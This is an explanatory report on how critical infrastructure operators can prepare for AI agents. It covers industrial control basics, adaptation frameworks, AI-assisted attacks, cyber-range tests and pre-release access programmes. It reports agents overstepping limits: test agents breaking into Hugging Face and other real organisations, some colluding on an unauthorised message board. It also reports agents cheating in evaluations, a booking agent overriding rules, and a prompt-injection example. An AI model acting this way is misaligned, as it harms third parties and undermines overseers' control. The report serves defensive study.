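# Preparing critical infrastructure operators for AI agents

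## What are critical infrastructure operators, and what does it mean to prepare them for AI agents?

Critical infrastructure means the systems that a society cannot do without for long, such as power grids, waterworks, hospitals, railways, communications networks and payment systems. Its operators are the organisations that own or run those systems. Operators have long automated their plants with devices that follow fixed instructions. They have recently begun to consider AI agents, software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human direction. Other people's agents can also reach an operator's systems, even if the operator uses no AI.

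Preparedness covers what operators and their partners do in advance to prevent, withstand and recover from harm involving AI agents. Those partners include governments, AI developers (the companies that train the models that agents run on) and vendors (the companies that build a model into a product or install it for an operator).

### Who the operators are

In 2001, shortly after the September 11 attacks, Congress defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their loss would have a debilitating impact on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The US government sorts them into 16 sectors. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) lists the European Union's 11 sectors as energy, transport, banking, finance, health, drinking water, wastewater, digital infrastructure, public administration, space and food.

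American agencies first tried to list the critical assets and guard them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the early surveys gave inconsistent results, and policy moved towards keeping whole functions going, so that less depends on any one component. The reason for this change is that one failure can cause others. In an example from the 2023 guide to securing industrial systems by NIST, the US standards institute, a grid company loses the microwave link it uses to monitor its transmission network, and a large generating unit goes offline because it lacks monitoring and control. A substation then loses power, and the resulting imbalance causes blackouts that affect refineries, pipelines and water treatment.

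Private companies own and operate most of this infrastructure in the United States, according to *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Operators vary widely in size. One company may run the transmission grid of an entire country, while some water systems serve only a few dozen people. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, defines a public water system as one that pipes drinking water to at least 15 connections, or to an average of at least 25 people for at least 60 days a year. There are over 148,000 of these systems, and nearly 50,000 of them serve the same homes all year. The Congressional Research Service's *Small Water Systems* reports that more than 91% of those year-round systems serve 10,000 people or fewer. FEMA's older *Community Water System Distribution* lists 28,804 systems with between 25 and 500 residents each, and 410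 in the largest size class.

This spread limits what anyone can sensibly recommend, because a measure that depends on a security team is of little use to a utility with a handful of staff. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded from a workshop on AI in critical infrastructure that differences in resources strongly affect which operators can adopt AI and which can manage its risks.

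### Why industrial systems change slowly

Most operators run two kinds of computer systems. Information technology (IT) handles email, billing and records. Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and devices that monitor and control physical processes, and its basic unit is the control loop. In a waterworks, a sensor measures the chlorine in the outgoing water, a controller compares the reading with a target value (the set point), and an actuator such as a dosing pump corrects the difference. The loop repeats at intervals ranging from milliseconds to minutes, without a person approving each cycle.

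An IT department worries first about the secrecy and accuracy of data, and it can usually reboot a faulty server. In OT, human safety comes first and protection of the process second, and NIST treats any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable. Availability ranks high because many of these processes run continuously, so restarting a controller may interrupt the water or power supply. Operators therefore often have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead and delay changes until then.

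The equipment is also old by the standards of office computing. IT components last three to five years, while OT components commonly last 10 to 15 and sometimes longer, so a controller installed in 2026 may well still be running in 2040. Many older devices lack encryption, error logging or password protection, and don't have the spare memory to add them. Some run operating systems whose makers no longer issue fixes. When a fix does exist, both the vendor and the operator need to test it thoroughly before it is installed. An operator that adds outside security software without the vendor's approval can lose its support contract. Remediation, which means checking, repairing and safely installing the fix for a known weakness, is therefore slow in OT mainly because of these constraints, not negligence.

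A hazardous process often has a safety system in addition to its ordinary controls, which brings the plant to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset threshold. Engineers have traditionally kept the two physically and logically separate, but some newer designs let them communicate. An interlock is an independent device or rule of this kind that blocks an unsafe physical action no matter who commands it.

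Engineers use the Purdue model to sort an industrial site's systems into levels, from field devices (level 0) to business networks (levels 4 and 5). In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies map established and potential uses of AI onto these levels. The table applies the levels to a waterworks.

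| Level | What sits there | Example device | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices that touch the process | Chlorine sensor | Supplies data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Programmable logic controller (PLC) that runs a dosing pump | Small predictive models that spot anomalies |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Screen on which staff watch and adjust the filters | Early warning of equipment faults |
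| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Historian, the database of past readings | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to staff |
| 4 and 5 | Business and corporate networks | Billing server | Language models and agents for office workflows, threat detection |

The level is a rough guide to how directly a mistake has physical effects. A wrong entry on the billing server costs money, while a wrong command at level 1 moves a pump. The guide is rough because the levels are less separate than the diagram shows. Operators have replaced much proprietary equipment with ordinary networking and added remote access, so an intruder who gets into the office network may be able to reach the lower levels.

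### What an agent adds to older automation

Operators were using AI well before the recent arrival of agents. CSET points out that they have used software for prediction and anomaly detection for many years, and CISA uses the term "AI" broadly enough to include even ladder logic, the step-by-step rules that a PLC follows.

A pump can illustrate how an AI agent differs from conventional control software and predictive models. Ladder logic switches the pump off when the tank is full; an engineer can read the entire program, and the same input always gives the same output. A predictive model, trained on years of vibration readings, estimates that a bearing will fail within a month, and a person decides what to do. An agent that receives the same estimate might look up the pump's history, order the bearing, book a crew and, if it has permission, slow the pump until the crew arrives, all without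 anyone having written that sequence beforehand. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), an agent can do this because it combines a large language model (a system trained to interpret and produce text) with external tools, outside data sources, a memory and planning workflows.

Infrastructure has long used machines that act without a human. AI agents differ in that their choice of steps is open-ended, which makes them harder to check. An engineer can test a fixed program against its list of inputs, but an agent has no such list. Developers also usually build some randomness into language models, so the same request may not produce the same answer twice. And because agents take instructions in ordinary language, attackers can slip in their own, which is called prompt injection. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate,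 an attacker hides instructions in a phishing email, and the agent that monitors the inbox downloads malware.

Sharma and Pursiainen argue that in a crisis, AI can cope with the kind of variation found in its training data but struggles with cascading failures, where it may fail to act, fall back on a rigid routine or repeat an earlier response. Their argument is conceptual, based on crisis research rather than experiments, and mostly concerns robots. They also grant that people under stress judge badly. They propose letting AI act alone only within limits that humans set. Bounded authority is the strict form of that idea, in which systems the agent cannot change enforce a fixed limit on what it may do.

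### Two dates and two directions

AI developers and operators use "deployment" for different events. Release is when a developer makes a model available outside the company. Operational deployment is when an operator lets an agent work in its own systems. The developer decides when to release a model and the operator decides when to deploy an agent, which affects what each can usefully do beforehand.

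Suppose a developer releases a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in industrial controllers. A town water utility that has never bought an AI product now faces a new risk, because attackers can use the model. The utility would need to prepare before the release, ideally with a warning from the developer. Pre-release access, in which selected organisations use a model before it is generally available, would let the utility's vendor find the flaws first and start fixing them.

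Suppose a grid company wants an agent to draft switching plans, the ordered steps crews follow to isolate a power line. The model may have been on the market for a year, and no outside event sets a deadline for deploying it. The company can run the agent in shadow mode, where it sees live data and proposes actions that staff record but do not carry out, and wait to deploy it until the company's engineers are satisfied.

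The other distinction is where the agent comes from. An operator that adopts an agent can choose its permissions, read its logs and revoke its credentials. It has none of those controls over an outside agent and can only govern what its own systems accept. CSET similarly divides the risk into failures of AI inside infrastructure and malicious use of AI against it, but this leaves out outside agents used without malicious intent. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (August 2026) describes one such case, in which an AI assistant booked classes in an Australian gym's system further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved the removal, and the agent could not undo it.

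A utility's customer portal could face the same problem as the gym's booking system. A booking system that enforces its own time limits would stop both careless and hostile agents, so the agent's intent matters less to the defence than one might expect. The two directions can also overlap. In the phishing example, the inbox agent belongs to the operator, but an outsider steers it.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

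*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts preparedness measures by where they act on a five-stage path to harm: developers create a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, a first harm occurs, and wider impact follows. Measures at the first two stages change the AI or limit who gets it. Adaptation takes the capability and its spread as given and reduces the damage at later stages. The paper compares this to climate policy, where societies cut emissions and also adjust to the warming that still occurs.

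Adaptation can act at each of the three later stages:

- **Avoid.** These measures make a harmful use harder or costlier, for instance by limiting access to the actuators it would need. In a waterworks that can be quite literal: the utility removes the remote connection to its pump controllers. For an agent it has adopted, bounded authority does the same job.
- **Defend.** The harmful use happens, and these measures lower the chance that it succeeds. A power company that detects an intrusion can warn others through an information-sharing centre (ISAC), a body through which the firms of one sector exchange warnings about threats, and they can block the same attack.
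- **Remedy.** The attack or error has succeeded, and these measures limit what follows. A hospital with backup generators keeps treating patients when the grid fails. Manual fallback, the ability to keep a service running without the AI system, belongs here as well.

Bernardi and colleagues present their examples as illustrations and make no claim about how well any of them works. The categories are also not sharply separated. The paper lists better intrusion detection under avoidance, though many operators would call it defence. The scheme still helps operators find gaps. For example, an operator with excellent firewalls but no way to run its pumps by hand has nothing under the third heading.

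They add a cycle of three steps. Society identifies and assesses the risks, then identifies and assesses possible responses, then implements the chosen ones and measures whether they work, which leads back to the first step. They define resilience as the capacity to keep this cycle going. For a water utility, the cycle might start with a warning that a new model can exploit a certain make of controller. The utility checks which of its sites use that make. It decides whether to install a fix, cut off remote access in the meantime, or do both. After making the changes, it tests whether the controller is still reachable.

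The difficulty is the speed of the cycle. Early information helps, and some of the most useful comes from the tests for dangerous capabilities that developers and outside evaluators run before a model is released. But operators still have to wait for the planned outage to complete the last step. POWER's *AI Agents* says that AI moves faster than infrastructure, and urges operators to treat recent escapes of agents from test environments as near-misses.

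### Why safeguards inside the model are not enough

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and filter their inputs and outputs. Bernardi and colleagues give several reasons not to rely on these safeguards alone. Some developers release models without them, as the French company Mistral has sometimes done. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it up, can often remove the safeguards cheaply, and users without the weights can sometimes get around them with carefully worded prompts. Weights also leak. Those of Meta's Llama model appeared online a week after Meta had offered them to researchers on request. The cost of matching a given capability also falls over time. The computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

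Safeguards also block good uses. If a model refuses to look for flaws in a controller, neither the utility's engineer nor an attacker can use it to find them.

Safeguards are still necessary, and Bernardi and colleagues propose adaptation as a complement to them. A safeguard in one widely used model protects thousands of small utilities at once, including those that could never protect themselves. Staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually, gives operators time to install fixes. Operators also need to prepare for the models and misuses that safeguards don't stop.

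Preparation also covers accidents, which safeguards against harmful requests do little to prevent. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems with tightly linked parts, because nobody can foresee how small failures will interact. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) applies this idea to agents and expects "normal AI accidents". "Inevitable" is a strong word for a forecast based on a theory of older technologies and scattered early incidents, most of them minor. But the mechanism is plausible in a plant where one agent reschedules a pump's maintenance while another shifts load onto that pump. Each action may be reasonable on its own, and neither agent has received a request it should refuse.

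## How can AI agents disrupt essential services, and what has happened so far?

An AI agent can contribute to the loss of an essential service in four ways. A person can use it to attack an operator. An agent working on another task can break into systems that its owner never meant it to touch. An operator's own agent can make a mistake or follow an attacker's instructions. Finally, many operators can depend on the same model and fail together. The table sets out each route as a chain of events. The service stops only if every event in the chain happens, so blocking one of them can be enough to keep it running.

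| Route | What starts it | What has to happen next | How the service stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person attacks with an agent | Someone directs an agent at an operator | The agent enters the office network, finds a way into the OT and works out which command does damage | Equipment shuts down or breaks, or staff switch systems off to contain the intrusion |
| An agent strays from its task | An agent has a goal and a connection to the outside world | It treats someone else's system as a means to the goal and gets in | Its actions damage the system, or the system's owner disconnects it |
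| An operator's own agent goes wrong | The agent misreads good information or trusts false information | It recommends or takes a harmful step, and neither staff nor an interlock stops it | Equipment trips, or a real fault goes unnoticed |
| Many operators share a model | Agents at many operators run on the same model | A bad update, an outage or an attack affects all of them at once | Several operators lose the same function and cannot cover for each other |

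### A person uses an agent to attack an operator

A well-documented attempt took place in Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker compromised several Mexican government organisations. One was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area, whose office network the attacker entered in January. Researchers at the security company Gambit later recovered the attacker's files and asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to help analyse them. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of these files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI models.

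The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion, write the tools and correct them when they failed, and used OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data. OpenAI confirmed to Infosecurity Magazine that the attacker had used GPT-4.1 to analyse and summarise stolen content, and said it had banned the accounts (*OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*).

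The attacker had not set out to reach industrial equipment and showed no real knowledge of it. While mapping the office network, Claude found a server that connects office systems with plant systems, recognised what it was and rated it a valuable target. It then tried to log in by guessing passwords, but none worked. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had breached the utility's operational controls.

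The attack stopped at a login page. The earlier steps are more worrying, because an intruder with no industrial background might never have noticed that server. Claude identified it within hours, and also cut the time needed to write attack tools from days or weeks to hours. Dragos saw no new techniques in the attack, and said its investigations of real attacks had not found autonomous AI disrupting infrastructure. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks and benefits if operators decide that passwords and firewalls are not enough, so its modest account of the AI's contribution is more credible.

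Even an attacker who reaches a controller may not know how to do damage with it. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) makes this argument from a review by the security company Kaspersky of about 40 industrial attacks in the second quarter of 2026. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder destroyed a refrigeration system's compressors by changing its settings, and engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system. By contrast, ZionSiphon, a piece of malware aimed at Israeli water plants, deletes itself because of an error in its targeting check, and its makers never finished the part that would have altered the water treatment. Many people want to damage a plant but few know how, so the threat to operators depends a good deal on whether AI models can supply that knowledge.

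### How well models attack in tests

Frenos, a company that sells security for industrial systems, tested whether models can plan such attacks, as Sabin reported in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (2026). The study came out in October 2026 and covered six leading commercial models and four open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. The researchers gave each model the target, the attacker's existing access, the possible actions and the goal. The model had to arrange the actions into a sequence, and the researchers checked in a simulator whether the sequence would reach the goal. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, the 16,980 tests comprised 13,884 single decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete plan and 576 simulated runs.

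Three commercial models produced working attack plans in 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% of attempts. The other three scored between 17.9% and 31.9%. The best foreign open-weight model reached 36.2% and the best American one 5.2%. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the gap comes from skill, age or a tendency to refuse. Yeni Şafak attributes the gap between commercial and open-weight models to safeguards, but a safeguard against attack planning should lower a model's score.

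These figures measure planning on paper. The models did not have to find a target or get into it, and Key4biz's *L'AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* notes that some plans skipped necessary steps or assumed access that the attacker did not have. Frenos also had a commercial interest in the result. But its set-up was fairly simple, and its chief technology officer expects that better tools around the models would have raised the scores.

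Frenos distinguished between how many attack paths a model solved at least once and how often its attempts succeeded. The first measure matters for an attacker working in private, who can keep trying and needs only one good plan. The success rate matters more on a live plant, where a failed attempt may alert the staff. As Sabin points out, unexpected traffic from a failed attack can also upset industrial equipment.

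Booz Allen, an American consulting firm that sells cybersecurity services, tested frontier AI models on real controllers. It built an isolated imitation of a factory with hundreds of devices and told the models only the network's boundaries. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models met all eight objectives, the last being to take control of a robotic arm and move it. One run went from the outer edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. A person had to approve every physical action, so the test did not show a model causing damage entirely on its own. Firewalls and other protections often only slowed the models. The models relied mostly on default passwords and the devices' normal functions, so operators can remove some of the weaknesses without any AI expertise.

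In a narrower experiment, researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to confirm that a known flaw in one industrial controller also existed in another, and to build an attack on the second controller, Cybersecurity Dive reported. They said an attacker would still face significant hurdles without human guidance.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with no product to sell to operators, tests advanced models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model tries to carry out a whole attack. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes its first two ranges, and AISI has since built harder ones.

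| Range | What it simulates | Results in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 32-step attack on a company network | May: a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | 7-step attack on an industrial control system | April: Claude Mythos Preview failed. May: the newer version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | Attack on a well-protected company network | December: GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in none |

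Cooling Tower is the closest of the three to an operator's plant, but its results are hard to interpret. AISI explained that the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of the network, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. The Decoder reported that the newer version was the first model to complete the range. Three successes in ten simulated attempts show that a model can complete the whole chain, but not how likely it would be to succeed against a real plant.

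AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December. It had spent five months building the range and had not planted any route through it. The models started without a login, and their one objective was to gain administrator control over the research part of the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

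The range had automated protection on its computers, but no security team was watching. A test like this can show that a route exists and that a model can find it, but not whether the model would reach the end before someone noticed, because no one is there to respond to its clumsy moves. Over 15 hours, a round-the-clock security team would have many chances to spot the intruder and cut its connection. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned, in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, that the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable team.

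Other conditions made the test easier. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and turned off one Windows protection. A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). Zero Energy simulates an office network, so it offers no direct evidence about pumps or breakers.

AISI nevertheless calls the results a lower bound, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Haigh thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The simulation's lack of defenders is also realistic for small operators, since a water system with a handful of staff has nobody watching its network at night.

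These abilities are also improving and spreading quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete on their own was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI has found that recent open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, and Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. A developer can ban an attacker's account, as OpenAI did in the Mexican case, but it can't cut off an attacker who has downloaded the model.

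### Attacks with AI since September 2026

The NCSC has observed a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, some of which have caused downtime (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers have taken software made for authorised security testing, which lets a model operate ordinary hacking tools, and combined it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC stresses that the attackers are exploiting old weaknesses and that the tools give them no new abilities. The tools do, however, make attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper.

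A cyberattack that a government has linked to AI disrupted services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions to millions of people. The department detected an intrusion on the night of 26 November and took a range of services offline as a precaution, Pylas reported in *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (2026). Payments continued as normal. The online platform for universal credit, the main working-age benefit, came back after six days, but pension and disability services were still offline on 2 December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026).

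The prime minister, Andy Burnham, called the attack AI-enabled but did not explain what the AI had done. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that his description is not a completed forensic finding. ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026) points out that it is also unclear whether an agent ran the intrusion or only helped the people who did. The department itself switched the services off. An operator that cannot tell how far an intruder has got may have to do the same, so an attacker can interrupt a service without understanding the equipment behind it.

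Many serious attacks have no known connection with AI. In the six months to October 2026, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and took a British gas-turbine plant offline for four days. Help Net Security, which reported these cases alongside the Booz Allen test, notes that nobody has publicly attributed any of them to AI. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 and found AI use at every stage of an attack, but the number of banned accounts does not show how much damage they caused. The NCSC considers it highly likely that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028.

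### An agent pursuing another task breaks into outside systems

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, without being told to attack it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. The agents should have been isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

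The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face therefore had no way of knowing whom to contact for a week after the attack ended. An operator in the same position would have to contain the intrusion without help from the agents' owner.

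Anthropic disclosed similar failures on 30 July. Three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems. Mobile Europe reports that in 10 of 122 test runs, agents had taken actions beyond what AISI intended, some of them directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions AISI counted, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber safeguards disabled, took the other two. A private security tester reported unsanctioned actions around the same time, according to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more 'unsanctioned' model hacks*.

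Several organisations had this problem within months, including a government institute that specialises in such tests, so it is hard to dismiss as one company's carelessness. AISI has also followed it up in simulations, where GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that others then install. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra with its cyber safeguards off completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

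All these agents were in tests of hacking skill, and some had their safeguards switched off. An agent that books hotel rooms has far less reason to break into anything, so the rates don't carry over to ordinary use. But an agent in ordinary use can also find that an outside system is useful for reaching its goal, and the incidents show that this can end in unauthorised access to real organisations. A resulting loss of power or water is an inference, but a reasonable one if the agent enters an operator's system, because industrial equipment handles unexpected commands badly, whatever the sender's goal.

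### An operator's own agent errs or is manipulated

Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) describe in *SoK* how a compromised AI assistant could disrupt a power grid. In their scenario, a transmission company installs a vendor's assistant that reads manuals, incident tickets and notes on the grid's layout to advise staff. An attacker tampers with one of those sources. During an emergency, the assistant recommends a switching action that appears to follow procedure but is unsafe. A tired operator with incomplete information accepts it, and the change puts more stress on neighbouring parts of the grid. Other tools then reuse the false information, so staff take longer to find the cause.

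In this scenario, the company's own employee carries out the harmful step with valid credentials and the attacker never accesses the control system, so security software looking for intruders would have little to detect. Requiring human approval does not necessarily help, because the person approving the step relies on the same assistant to understand the situation.

Thapa and colleagues' scenario is hypothetical, but there is evidence for some of its parts. AISI's work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggests that attackers can corrupt a model's training data more easily than researchers had believed. Models also make the kinds of mistakes described in the scenario without any attacker. In the Frenos study, they left out necessary steps and relied on access they did not have, and a maintenance plan with the same faults could be dangerous. In the Booz Allen test, a model changed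 the wrong version of an operator's screen and detected the mistake only when nothing happened. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which suggests that an agent told to reduce alarms, for example, might silence them instead of fixing the fault.

The claim that such an error would get past an operator's staff and interlocks and interrupt a service is still an inference. The public record is a poor guide to how often such errors occur, because an operator that catches a bad recommendation in time has little reason to disclose it. Some operators may not know they are exposed. Thapa and colleagues use the term "shadow AI" for AI tools that staff use without approval, such as a public chatbot that a technician consults about a faulty controller. That technician can pass on a wrong answer even if the company has never bought an AI product.

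### Many operators depend on one model

Operators usually protect themselves against failure with redundancy, so that if one system fails, another takes over. This works when the two fail independently. Suppose two neighbouring grid companies each use an agent to forecast demand, and each agent makes a serious error on 1 day in 100. If the errors are independent, both agents will make one on the same day only about once in 10,000 days. If both agents run on the same model and the same conditions trigger the error, this could happen as often as once in 100 days, and neither company would see the difference in its own records.

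Thapa and colleagues call this common-mode risk. It can come from anything the operators share, including the model, the cloud service that runs it, the channel that delivers updates and the documents the agents draw information from. An attacker who corrupts one of these, or a developer that releases a faulty update, affects organisations that are otherwise unconnected.

Conventional software has already caused failures of this kind, which can spread through a shared supplier without any AI model being involved. In 2026 hackers targeted refrigeration software that supermarkets across Europe use, and some British meat suppliers found that their fridges had heated up overnight, Pylas reports.

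The evidence that copies of an AI model tend to go wrong in the same way is indirect. Most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's incident came from one model, which is consistent with this idea, but a failure rate can't be calculated without the number of runs per model. In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents took the same wrong course, but they were exchanging messages, so they did not reach it independently. Neither incident involved separate operators losing a service at the same time. The size of that risk depends on how many operators use the same model for the same task. Operators may not be able to find this out if a vendor has built the model into a product.

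### Which routes have the strongest evidence

One way AI agents can disrupt essential services is by helping people attack them. Investigators have reconstructed an attempted attack on a water utility from the attacker's own files, and several independent tests show that models can do most of the work of an attack. So far, there is no confirmed case in which an agent's actions stopped a physical process.

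Agents that stray from their task rank second. Their intrusions were real, and the organisations running the agents have acknowledged them, so AI's role is less in doubt than in the British benefits attack. They rank lower because the intrusions began in security tests and the link to an essential service is still hypothetical.

The risks in this section are ordered by strength of evidence, not by possible damage. Errors by an operator's own agent, and manipulation of that agent, come third because there is laboratory evidence for the individual weaknesses but only a scenario connecting them. Shared dependence on one model comes last because the case for it rests on reasoning about redundancy and on the history of other software. Even so, a failure in a widely used model could affect more people at once than an attack on any single utility.

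## How do AI companies work with operators before a model is released?

If a new AI model is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, its developer can give selected organisations access before release. This gives them time to repair the software they make or depend on before attackers have a model of similar strength. Anthropic did this in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's Daybreak service offers its models to approved defenders for security work. On 8 October 2026, Anthropic added the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which focuses on the industrial systems behind power, water and transport.

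Glasswing is the clearest case of pre-release access. Much of Daybreak runs on OpenAI's mainline models, and the October programme focuses more on getting help into industrial systems than on early use of a particular model. All three face the difficulty that models now find weaknesses much faster than people can repair them.

### The steps from a new model to a repaired system

The AI developer controls the early steps and the last one. Most of the repair work falls to other organisations.

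| Step | Who acts | What can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Choose participants | AI developer | It picks large technology firms and overlooks the makers of industrial equipment |
| Vet them | AI developer | Weak checks let the model reach an attacker; slow checks hold up defenders |
| Agree confidentiality | AI developer and participants | Loose terms expose unrepaired weaknesses; strict terms stop participants from warning others |
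| Give access | AI developer | Participants lack the staff or the computing budget to use the model |
| Find weaknesses | Participants, or the developer itself | Nobody searches the old software that runs a plant |
| Verify them | Security specialists | Findings pile up faster than people can check them |
| Warn the affected suppliers | Whoever found the weakness | The warning arrives late or joins a long queue |
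| Repair | Suppliers write the fix, operators install it | The fix exists, but the operator has to wait for a planned outage |
| Widen release | AI developer | The model goes on general sale before operators have installed the fixes |

The public knows little about how developers choose and vet participants. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) states that each new organisation has to meet the company's security requirements before it gets the model. It adds that a major attack on most of the participants could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic would not disclose which organisations or countries it had admitted, according to IDM's *Anthropic Expands AI Cyber Defence Program to ANZ*. A water utility therefore has to ask the maker of its controllers directly whether it is taking part. The secrecy is useful because a published list would show attackers whose software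 may contain many known but unrepaired weaknesses.

The software industry already has a convention for warnings and repairs, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Whoever finds a weakness tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a fix before publishing the details. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the finder usually publishes 90 days after discovery or, if a fix appears sooner, about 45 days after the fix. The delay gives users time to update before attackers learn how the weakness works.

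These timings suit office software better than industrial equipment. Suppose a researcher reports a weakness in a pump controller, the maker issues a fix on day 60, and the details become public around day 105. A utility whose next planned outage falls on day 180 would leave the controller exposed to a publicly known weakness for about 75 days, unless it could protect the controller in another way, such as by cutting off remote access. POWER notes that the gap can last months or years in substations and power stations, partly because some fixes also need regulatory approval.

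In May and June, Anthropic said the general release of models like Mythos Preview depended on better safeguards against misuse, which it said no developer yet had. Good safeguards would help operators, but Anthropic could finish them long before operators finished their repairs. It also expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and warned that some might release theirs without safeguards.

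### What Glasswing found, verified and repaired

Anthropic began with the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and large technology companies, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft. It also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software and offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

Within a month, the participants had found more than 10,000 weaknesses of high or critical severity in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 weaknesses in one version of its Firefox browser. The total of 10,000 counts all reported findings, whether or not the participants verified or repaired them.

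More has been published about open-source software, code that anyone may read and reuse and that volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and published the status of its findings as of 22 May.

| Stage, for weaknesses rated high or critical | Number by 22 May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reported a weakness | 6,202 |
| People checked it | 1,752 |
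| It proved real | 1,587 |
| It proved real and the severity rating held up | 1,094 |
| Anthropic told the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers fixed it | 75 |

The 530 include some that nobody had checked first, because certain maintainers had asked for the raw findings.

About nine in ten of the checked weaknesses were real, a good rate for an automated search. The numbers fall mainly because people must do the work that follows. Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces each weakness, reassesses its severity, looks for an existing fix and writes a report. The maintainers then need about two weeks on average to fix a serious one. Several told Anthropic they were badly overstretched, and some asked it to report more slowly.

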